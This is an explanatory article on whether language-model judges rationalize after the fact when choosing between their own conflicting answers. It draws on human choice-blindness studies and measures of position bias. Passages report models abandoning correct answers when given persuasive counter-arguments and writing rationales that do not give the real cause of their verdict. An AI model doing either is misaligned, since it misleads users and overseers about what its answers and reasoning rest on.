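# Post hoc rationalization when language models judge between their own conflicting answers

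## The question and the human experiments behind it

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. One obvious remedy is to show the model both answers and ask which is right. It will pick one and usually explain why. The explanation may describe what led the model to its choice. But the choice may instead have been caused by something irrelevant, such as which answer came last, with the model then producing reasons to fit it. This is called post hoc rationalization, and psychologists were studying it in people decades before chatbots existed.

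In an invented example, someone asks a model whether Venice or Vladivostok is further north. It answers Venice, then Vladivostok in a fresh conversation. The person pastes both answers into one prompt, with Venice first, and asks the model to choose. It picks Vladivostok, citing the city's bitter winters and freezing harbour. When the person reverses the order, the model picks Venice, explaining that Venice is above 45 degrees north and Vladivostok is at about 43. The second explanation is factually correct, but if the model picks whichever answer comes last, neither explanation gives the real reason for its choice.

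The two replies in this example are conflicting answers because they come from the same model and cannot both be right. The model that chooses between them is the judge, its choice is the verdict, and its written reasons are the rationale.

### Two claims that can come apart

The suspicion about Venice and Vladivostok combines two claims. The order claim is that the verdict depends on an answer's position or when it was given, not on its content. The rationale claim is that the judge writes its reasons to fit a verdict that something else has already determined.

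The order claim and the rationale claim can each be true without the other. A judge that always picked the last answer, and wrote "I chose this one because it came last", would support the order claim and refute the rationale claim. A judge might also pick Venice in both orders because it had learned the right fact in training, then justify the pick with a comparison of coastlines that played no part in it. In that case the content of the answers determined the verdict, but the rationale was still made up afterwards. So if an experimenter reverses two answers and the verdict flips, the result shows that order matters, but the experimenter still has to test whether the rationale gives the real reason.

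There is little doubt that the order of options can affect a language model's answer. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gave a model 32 made-up yes/no cases twice, once with the letter A standing for yes and once with the options reversed. In the plainest layout, the model's answer changed in 27 of the 32 cases. The experimenters took each answer from the model's scores for the two letters, so there was no rationale to assess.

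The direction of the effect is less predictable. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a question and sources that contradicted each other. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, was more accurate when the trustworthy source came first. GPT-4o, from the same generation, was less accurate in that order, and o3-mini showed no clear difference. Neither experiment had a model judge its own answers. Together, though, they are reason enough to take the claim about order seriously and to distrust any simple rule that models favor the last answer.

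### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of small steps. For a prompt c and an answer of n tokens,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

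This same procedure produces both true and false statements, and *PatchLens* (2026) makes this point with one item in its quiz for non-experts.

The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities or some adjusted version of them. This process, called sampling, is how a model comes to contradict itself. If the model gives Venice a 60% chance and Vladivostok 40%, two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time. Researchers sometimes make use of this variation. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had each model answer every question on the American law-school entrance test five times and kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

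A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. To produce its next reply, it processes the whole text, including its own earlier turns. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Some systems remove this reasoning from earlier turns, so when someone later asks the model to defend an answer, it may no longer have the reasoning that led to it.

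The model doesn't keep a separate record of what it answered. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the conversation. It has only the transcript and the internal states it computes from it, which can hold a good deal that the words don't state. If someone edits an earlier turn and runs the model on the edited version, the model has no memory of the original to compare it with.

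Because a language model writes one token at a time, a rationale written after the verdict cannot have caused it, although the computation that produced the verdict may have involved the same considerations. A rationale written before the verdict can influence it, but the model might have reached the same verdict without it.

### Identical stockings

Unlike models, people have a memory of what they chose and some access to what they were thinking at the time. The experiments suggest that this helps less than one would expect.

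In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported two studies run in shops and presented as a consumer survey. They had tried to test the effect of smell, but that failed and they found an effect of position instead. In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Many seemed worried that the interviewer was mad.

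Because the stockings were identical, no explanation that cited a difference in quality could have been true. The companion study, with 378 people, used four different nightgowns, so a person who praised the fabric may have been right. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes all the garments as identical, but the original paper does not. The stocking study also used a single fixed row, so it cannot show whether people favoured a place on the table or the pair they saw last. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people look from left to right and, as shoppers do, hold off on the early items in favour of later ones. If so, viewing order mattered and the place on the table was incidental. Studies of language models face the same difficulty.

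The same paper describes a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hard solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and most of them then solved the problem within about 45 seconds. A little under a third eventually credited the hint. But when Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped. So even the people who correctly credited the swinging cord may only have been guessing.

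Nisbett and Wilson's explanation was that people asked for the cause of a judgment consult their general theories of what causes such judgments, and answer correctly when the theory is right. One way to resist the sceptical conclusion that many readers draw from this is to deny that the stockings case tested introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that shoppers were asked about the psychological causes of a decision, which introspection is not directed at, and that they answered by reasoning and looking back. This may well defend introspection, but it does little for anyone who wants to rely on stated reasons, because they want to know the causes.

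The other reply is that a reason can be an accurate description even when it doesn't identify the cause. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 AI responses. Features the survey never asked about, such as length and formatting, correlated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. Yet the reasons people gave for picking a response did track how they perceived it. Someone who says "I chose it because it was helpful" may be reporting a real impression of helpfulness without knowing that the response's length helped create it.

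### Swapped faces

The stockings result is a pattern across a group, and it doesn't show which people chose the right-most pair because of its position. Some of them would have chosen that pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who give reasons for a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had just rejected, then asked for the reasons for the choice.

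Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants detected the swap no more often when the two faces looked very different than when they looked alike, though unlimited viewing time helped somewhat. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some explanations of swapped choices cited features that only the wrong face had. One participant who had picked a blonde said of the other woman, "I chose her because she had dark hair". Such explanations must be confabulation, a sincere but ungrounded account of one's own choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face, so a trace of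 the actual choice had survived the swap. One participant, holding the photo of the solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulated too, because they look so similar to confabulated ones. The similarity doesn't establish this, since a true account and an invented one may be equally detailed and confident but have different origins. It does mean that a listener has little hope of telling them apart by their wording, which is the most important finding for anyone reading a language model's rationale.

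Choice blindness may partly reflect trust in the experimenter, as well as a failure to keep track of one's choices. The first experiment in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) staged a computer crash halfway through, which an actor playing the experimenter fixed either smoothly or helplessly. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had seen the helpless experimenter noticed, compared with 11% of those who had seen the smooth one. The groups were small, and the difference was no longer statistically clear by the following swap. Still, participants seem to accept a false record partly because they have no reason to doubt the people who keep it.

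### Reversed opinions

Few people have much at stake when they judge strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated statements on current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper on the clipboard then peeled away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the participant's ratings unchanged. The experimenters asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

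Participants corrected 44% of the reversals on principles and 50% on current issues, and 69% of them accepted at least one reversal. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. Mild opinions can't account for the undetected reversals, because the average one moved the participant's position by 4.4 points on the scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

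In 2018 Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked what happens afterwards. Participants used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political proposals along a line from 0 to 100. The software moved two of their marks to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only confirmed the displayed answers, while the other half also gave their reasons. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. In both the first experiment, with 140 people, and a replication, with 232, participants accepted about half of the altered answers.

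| Answers on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and accepted, replication | 67% | 47% |
| Never altered, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Never altered, replication | 13% | 17% |

Accepted answers moved about 17 points on the 100-point line when people only confirmed them, and roughly 10 points more when people also defended them. How long a person spent defending an accepted answer made no measurable difference.

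The evidence that giving reasons increased the shift is weaker than the evidence that the false record caused one. Participants who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so the altered answers they accepted may have been on questions where they held their views least firmly. Across all altered answers, including corrected ones, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either. Including corrected answers would be expected to shrink the difference somewhat, because they barely shifted. The software chose which answers to alter at random, and the altered answers shifted 12 to 13 points more than the rest within minutes, counting both the alterations participants noticed and those they missed.

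Researchers have since tried such swaps on language models and on the people who rate AI answers, as in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026).

### Confabulation, lying and error

Confabulation is easily confused with lying and with error. The shopper who says she chose a stocking for its knit, when all the stockings were identical, is confabulating, because she believes what she says. She would be lying if she knew she had taken the nearest pair and praised the knit to avoid looking lazy. If she chose a nylon pair because she thought it was silk, and said so, she would be making an error, since her reason would be false but would still have driven her choice.

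In post hoc rationalization, the decision comes first and the reasons are fitted to it afterwards. Suppose a manager hires a friend's son because of the friendship, then writes a memo on the young man's qualifications. The memo is a rationalization whether or not the manager believes it, and even if every line in it is accurate. Of these terms, post hoc rationalization is the easiest to apply to a language model, because an experimenter can test whether reasons produced a verdict without first deciding whether a model can be sincere.

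### A false report or a new choice?

Philosophers disagree about what mistake a person makes when a swap fools her. On one view, she chose face A and still prefers it, but misreports her choice because she wrongly believes she picked B. On the other, being told that she picked B led her to prefer B, so she has made a new choice. Her reasons for B are then an honest statement of what she now thinks, and her mistake is not noticing that she changed her mind.

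One argument for the new-choice reading is that we normally believe people about what they prefer, even if they said something different a minute ago. But people often explain their choices in the past tense, which counts against it. "I chose her because she had dark hair" is a false account of the original choice on either reading, even if the speaker has since come to like dark hair.

The two readings predict different choices when the person sees the same pair again. If she only misreported, her old preference is intact and she should go back to A. If she made a new choice, she should stay with B. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports this test with 40 people. Participants picked their original face again 93% of the time without a swap, 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% of the time after a swap they had not noticed. So in somewhat more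 than half of the unnoticed cases, they switched to the face they had been tricked into defending.

Neither reading explains all of that. Participants also rated the faces one at a time at the end, and the faces they had first rejected scored higher if a swap had presented them as the participant's choice (5.2 against 4.6 out of 10). Someone who favors the misreporting reading could argue that people who switched were only trying to be consistent with what they thought they had said, but these final ratings involved no pair to be consistent about.

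Memory tests do little to distinguish the misreporting reading from the new-choice reading. In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) found that people recognised the faces about as well after unnoticed swaps as without them, but were right only 44% of the time about whether a face had been their choice, compared with 78% when there had been no swap. The misreporting reading requires a false memory of this kind, but the new-choice reading is equally compatible with one, since on that reading people's false belief about what they chose produces the new preference.

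An experimenter can test a language model in a way that is impossible with a person, by asking the original question again both in the conversation that contains the swap and in a fresh one. If the model keeps the swapped answer in the first but returns to its usual answer in the second, the swap changed its choice only while the altered transcript was in its context. By contrast, some of the change in Strandberg's participants lasted for a week.

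## How to obtain two conflicting answers and ask for a choice

The simplest way to get conflicting answers from a model is to ask it the same question several times in separate conversations. Because sampling is random, the answers may differ.

On open-ended work the answers vary a great deal. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read the same 1,000 customer comments ten times and name, for example, the top three complaints. They measured how far two runs differed as

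churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and M is the number that match in meaning. The average was 0.765, so fewer than a quarter of the themes had a match in the other list. This probably overstates the contradiction, since two people can sort the same complaints into different categories without either being wrong.

Questions with a single right answer give cleaner conflicts. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. About 76% of the solutions were right, and 27 problems had at least one right solution, so at least five problems must have had both right and wrong solutions.

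An experimenter can also reword the question. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), edits to the question with a strength of zero still changed the answer, often more than 20% of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary sampling variation. If a model contradicts itself on 15% of questions when the wording stays the same, a rate of 20% after rewording is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

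### Asking for the correct answers, then the incorrect ones

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, got conflicting answers from a fixed list of candidates by asking a model which were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. In one case GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, and the options were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It named 9 when asked for the correct answers, and 9, 10 and 11 when asked for the incorrect ones.

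They scored the conflict as

PRIN = 1 − F1(D, A∖R),

where D is the set the model called correct, and A∖R is what remains of the full list after removing everything it called incorrect. F1 is the overlap between the two sets: twice the number of shared items, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. In the GPT-4 example D is {9} and the remainder is {7, 8}, so the overlap is zero and the score is 1, or 100 on the percentage scale. But suppose the model had listed 7, 8 and 10 as incorrect and simply left out 11. The remainder would be {9, 11} and the score would be a third, though the model had contradicted itself only by omission. The average scores, from about 40 for GPT-4 to about 80 for Llama 3 8B, are therefore not the share of questions on which a model reversed itself.

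Part of the effect seems to come from difficulty with the word "incorrect". Across six models, the scores correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate test of negation, and a one-sentence reminder of what "incorrect options" means lowered GPT-4's score. Only one score comes from a model judging its own answers. GPT-4 wrote all the candidates for one of the three question sets, on which it scored about 39, while the other two sets came with ready-made options.

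A related method asks for an answer in one conversation and the rule behind it in another. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, found that GPT-4's rule matched its separately given answer 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the older text-davinci-003 and 15% expected by chance. The models were poor at judging whether their own rule and answer matched. GPT-4 underestimated how often they did, and the older models overestimated it.

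### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Some conflicts appear only when the experimenter asks for a different kind of answer. In the classic human case, people who choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win often put a higher price on the second bet. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces this finding to Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, and to Grether and Plott, who brought it into economics in 1979.

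Language models do this too. A 2026 experiment made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets in which one bet was safer and the other paid more, plus eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. Each model made ten choices per pair and gave ten selling prices per bet under each of three wordings, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. No call included text from any other.

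Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and q the chance that the model prices the safer bet higher, counting ties as half. The inconsistency rate is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

A model that chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. With the main wording, the four models averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest.

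The 48.4% alone isn't evidence of anything but noise, because a model that chose and priced at random would score 50%. The direction of the conflicts is better evidence. At the lowest setting, choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher accounted for 38.9 points of the total, and the reverse for only 9.5, whereas random answers would split evenly. The smallest disagreement possible under any pairing of the choices and prices, |p − q|, was 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. With only ten samples, random answers would also score somewhat above zero on this measure, but they would often be inconsistent even when one bet was plainly better, and the models rarely were. The models were not asked to resolve the conflicts.

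Stated beliefs and bets can conflict in a similar way. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely future events were, then showed them market odds and had them bet. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time. Each model mostly kept to the same side, though, when the experimenters changed the payoff it was to maximise.

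### Three ways to lay out the choice

The experimenter can show the model two conflicting answers in several ways. One is to paste both into a new prompt as candidates, as the person asking about Venice and Vladivostok did. Another is to leave both in a single conversation as the model's earlier turns and ask which is right. The experimenter can also show the model only one of the answers and ask whether it is correct.

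The fresh prompt is the easiest design to interpret. Both answers appear in the user's message, so neither looks more like the model's own work, and swapping them shows how much their order affects the choice. The prompt doesn't show which answer was produced first unless the experimenter adds labels such as "earlier" and "later". The experimenter can vary these labels independently of the order in which the answers appear.

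In an ordinary conversation, the order in which the model gave its answers can't be separated from their position in the text. Suppose the model answers Venice, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model answers Vladivostok. If the user then asks for a final choice and the model picks Vladivostok, it may favour the answer it gave later or the one nearer to the final question. The model also wrote Vladivostok with Venice in view, so Vladivostok may read as a correction, and a preference for it can't be interpreted as an effect of recency. Editing the transcript to put Vladivostok first doesn't help much, because the answer placed first in a transcript also appears to have been given first.

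Results from conversations can look dramatic for this reason. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option. Seven frontier models abandoned their correct answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. The argument was more recent than the model's answer and also offered reasons, so the flip rate can't separate the effect of recency from the effect of the reasons.

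Experiments should separately control for who appears to have written each answer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same code or action when it appeared either in a user's message or in what looked like the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated it more favourably in the model's turn, but a sentence stating that the model was the author had little effect by itself. Nikeghbal and colleagues, by contrast, found that attributing the counter-argument to the model raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average. The tasks were different enough that both results may hold, so an experimenter should treat the turn an answer appears in and any label naming its author as separate cues.

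Hiding one answer creates a different problem, because only the visible answer then has a position in the prompt, an apparent date and an apparent author. If the model stands by that answer, the cause could be any of these, or simply that the model saw it. The experimenter needs to know what the model would have said without seeing either answer, so some experiments hide the model's first answer altogether.

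| Layout | Place in the prompt | Time of production | Apparent authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers in a fresh prompt | Separable by reversing the order | Invisible unless labelled | Same for both |
| Both as the model's turns in one conversation | Confounded with time | Confounded with place | Same for both |
| One visible, one hidden | Confounded with visibility | Confounded with visibility | Confounded with visibility |

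In every layout, the experimenter also has to decide whether to show the reasoning behind the answers. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a visible chain of thought could mislead a judge about whether an answer was right, about equally for the judge's own answers and another model's. One answer may therefore beat another only because its reasoning is shown, so a fair comparison shows the reasoning for both or for neither.

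### Facts, taste and the distance between answers

When a question has a known answer, the experimenter can check whether a verdict is right as well as whether it is stable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with reference answers. When reversing the order of a pair changed the verdict, the judge's original verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Verdicts that stayed the same were right 60% to 69% of the time. A stable verdict is therefore better evidence than an unstable one, but the judges were still wrong on about a third of the stable pairs.

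Questions of taste have no such check. A model that switches between two product descriptions when their order changes may simply have no preference, which isn't a mistake in the way that placing Vladivostok north of Venice is. But an experimenter can measure how much of the apparent preference comes from position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed choices between texts and found that the share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the items containing its own product descriptions, against 26% of the others. This made the model appear to dislike its own writing, but the effect almost vanished among items it decided the same way in both orders.

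A model can accept two conflicting answers even to a factual question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a changed answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but confirmed both the old and the new one when asked to check each separately. A forced choice between the two would hide this, and something like the order of the answers could easily decide the verdict because the model has so little reason to prefer the content of either.

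*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position effects are largest when the two answers are close in quality. An overall average therefore depends heavily on which pairs the experimenter collected, which is one reason to sort pairs by the size of the quality gap. If a judge goes by position on 80% of close pairs and 5% of lopsided ones, position would decide 65% of its verdicts on a test with 80% close pairs, but only 12.5% on a test with 10% close pairs.

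The measure of quality must be independent of the verdict under test. For code it can be whether the program passes its tests, and for essays it can be ratings by other people or models. How often the model gives each answer is a useful extra measure of which answer it favors, but a model can strongly favor a wrong answer.

### How well models choose among their own samples

If models couldn't tell their good answers from their bad ones at all, there would be little point in asking what else sways them. In 2024 that looked like a real possibility. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, drew several answers to each question from a model and then showed the model all of them and asked for the best. They compared the average score of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random from the same candidates:

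DG-DIFF = S(chosen) − S(random).

The study tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's choices among its own answers were not significantly better than random ones. On trivia, LLaMA-2 7B scored 20.2% with its own choices and 37.1% with random ones.

The test was harder to pass than it sounds because the averages covered every question, while choosing can only help on questions where some candidates are better than others. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the school mathematics right with a random pick, so it could gain at most 6.4 points, and it gained 0.7. When the experimenters replaced the wrong candidates with less plausible ones, such as wrong numbers multiplied or divided by 100, the models chose better. The experimenters also suggested that training on next-token prediction might partly explain the weak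 results, because two models with a different kind of training did better.

Newer models trained on next-token prediction have since chosen well, which makes it hard to see the 2024 result as a fixed limit. Toshniwal and colleagues put eight of a Qwen3 model's own solutions into one prompt and asked the same model for the best. On AIME 2024 the results were:

| Model | One sample | Model's own choice | Most common answer | Best possible choice |
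|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 48.8% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 90.0% |

The smallest model chose barely better than chance and would have scored much higher by majority vote. Training on selection raised its score from 48.8% to 65.0%, so much of its weakness was in comparing solutions. Choosing between code solutions was harder. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B's own choices raised its score only from 55.8% to 58.3%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 67.0%.

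The way the experimenter asks for the choice also affects how often the model picks a correct answer. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight fixes for each of 300 real software bugs. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs. Having the model score each fix separately and taking the highest-scoring one raised this to 28.3%, and having it compare fixes in pairs raised it to 33.3%. Separate scores tend to bunch at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, another model gave 12 of its 16 solutions ten out of ten, though only four were correct. In a comparison, the model only has to pick the better of two solutions.

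That may explain most of a more negative result in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), where Qwen3-235B scored 12 of its own candidates one at a time. Picking answers this way did no better than taking the most common answer on nearly every benchmark, and on AIME 2024 it did worse (30.0% against 36.7%). Liu concludes that a model cannot judge between its own outputs, but the experiment tested only separate scoring, and the most common answer is harder to beat than a random pick. The model also scored far below the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the same competition, so the two experiments must have run their models very differently.

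For plain facts, whether a model is better at choosing an answer than producing one seems to depend on how much it has read about the subject. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for old share-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, and separately asked them to accept the true value and reject a false one. The models could do neither task on the most obscure items and both on the best-covered ones. On items in between, they could recognise the right answer but not produce it. The experimenters supplied the false values, though, and a model's own wrong answers may be harder for it to reject.

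## How to measure the effect of order on the choice

In the basic test, used in the Venice and Vladivostok example, the judge sees the same two answers in both orders. Running the test on many pairs gives a general measure of the effect.

Order consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This share is hard to interpret by itself, because a judge can also change its verdict by chance. A good test therefore repeats each order several times. It also includes pairs of identical answers, and it varies each answer's position independently of what the prompt says about when the model produced that answer.

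### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs once in each order, which makes 400 verdicts.

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first place |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 130 | 130 |
| First-placed answer both times | 50 | 100 |
| Second-placed answer both times | 20 | 0 |

Order consistency is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Yet the first place wins only 230 of the 400 verdicts, or 57.5%, which looks like a mild preference. If f is the share of pairs in which the first place wins twice, and s the share in which the second place does, then

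first-place share = 0.5 + (f − s)/2 = 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.10)/2 = 0.575.

Only the difference between f and s matters here, so preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. A judge that always chose the first answer in half of the pairs and the second answer in the other half would score exactly 50% without ever considering the answers' content.

The 50 to 20 split shows that, overall, this judge favours whichever answer comes first. Without this preference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001).

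It's harder to say how many of the 70 inconsistent pairs are due to order. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have an order consistency of 50%. It would pick whichever answer came first in both orders for 25% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for another 25%. Some of the 70 pairs may therefore be due to chance. The 20 pairs that went to the second place may be chance too, or the judge may favour the second place on those pairs, but there is no way to tell with only one verdict per order.

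### Repeats and identical answers

Repeats solve this problem by showing how often the judge changes its verdict when nothing has changed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and the reversed prompt once. They then calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by a plain repeat.

If the judge in the example changed 35% of its verdicts after a swap and 15% after a repeat in the same order, the excess would be 20 points. For an erratic judge, the excess slightly understates the effect of order, because random variation can reverse a change that order caused.

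The experimenter has to repeat each order separately to distinguish a position effect from chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, and on one pair 56% did. But Yagubyan shuffled the order between repeats, so these figures mix chance with any position effect. One judge also preferred the answer labeled A on 72% of the questions, but one model wrote all the A answers and another wrote all the B answers, so that figure may reflect which model wrote them.

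An experimenter who wants to know what happened on one particular pair needs many repeats. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, and the least stable pairs needed more than 50 verdicts. A few repeats per pair are enough to estimate the average effect over hundreds of pairs, because the chance variation averages out.

Turning off the randomness in sampling does not replace reversing the order, because a judge that always picks the first answer will still agree with itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with the randomness turned off. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself when it saw the same prompts again, but it also had the strongest preference for one position of the 21 judges.

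Giving a model two identical answers to judge is like Nisbett and Wilson's test with identical stockings. Neither copy can be better, so any consistent preference must come from the copies' positions or labels. Prompts usually label the first answer A, and a model may favor that letter, so the experimenter should label the first answer B in half of the trials. However, a forced choice between two copies of the same text is an odd task, and the judge may show a bias that has little influence when the answers differ. The experimenter can check this by comparing the results with those from pairs of different answers.

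### Quality, place and time in one formula

A logistic model makes that comparison possible. It treats the odds of a choice as the result of several influences added together. For answers X and Y,

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = q + β·s + γ·t.

P(X) and P(Y) are the probabilities that the judge picks each answer. The quality term q is how strongly the judge prefers X apart from any effect of place or time, though this preference may be mistaken. The place term s is +1 if X comes first and −1 if Y does. The time term t is +1 if the prompt presents X as the later answer, −1 if it presents X as the earlier one, and 0 if it gives no dates. A positive β means the judge favors the answer that comes first, and a positive γ means it favors the answer presented as later, which is a recency effect.

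Without dates, the log-odds are q + β in one order and q − β in the other. Half their sum is q and half their difference is β. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for a version that also allows ties. They point out that a single order gives only the sum of the two terms, so it can't distinguish a judge that favors X from one that favors whichever answer comes first.

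Suppose q is 0.4, so the judge would pick X about 60% of the time if order didn't matter. If β is 1, the judge picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 35% when X comes second. When X is the clear winner, with q at 3 and the same β, moving X from first to second lowers the rate only from 98% to 88%. The same preference for the first answer therefore changes far more verdicts on close pairs than on pairs with a clear winner.

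For identical answers q is zero, so the choices depend on β alone. If the judge picks the first copy in 70 of 100 trials, β is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is much smaller for the real pairs, the judge favors the first answer mostly when it has no other basis for choosing.

Measuring γ requires four versions of each prompt, one for each combination of X first or second and X earlier or later. In an ordinary conversation the earlier answer always comes first, so s equals −t and the log-odds are q plus or minus (β − γ). The experimenter can then find β − γ, but not β or γ separately. A judge that strongly favoured whichever answer came first and just as strongly favoured newer answers would appear unaffected by order.

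The same formula can include other influences on the choice. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimates the effect of position together with the effects of features of the answers, such as how elaborate they are. The effect of position is easier to isolate because the experimenter can change the order without changing the answers, whereas making an answer more elaborate may also make it better.

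The formula does assume that β is the same for every pair, and that is doubtful.

### Which models favour which place

Norman's team had their 21 judges compare chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human judgments. They measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues reported only the size of the gap, so the figures don't show whether a model favoured the first or second answer. The figures are also based on overall rates, like the one that made the judge in the 200-pair example look nearly even-handed.

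Whether models favor the first or the second position can depend on the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six fairly small models compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. Humans had already rated all the texts. The table gives order consistency for the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and the quarter with the widest gap. It also gives the share of inconsistent pairs in which the models chose whichever text came first.

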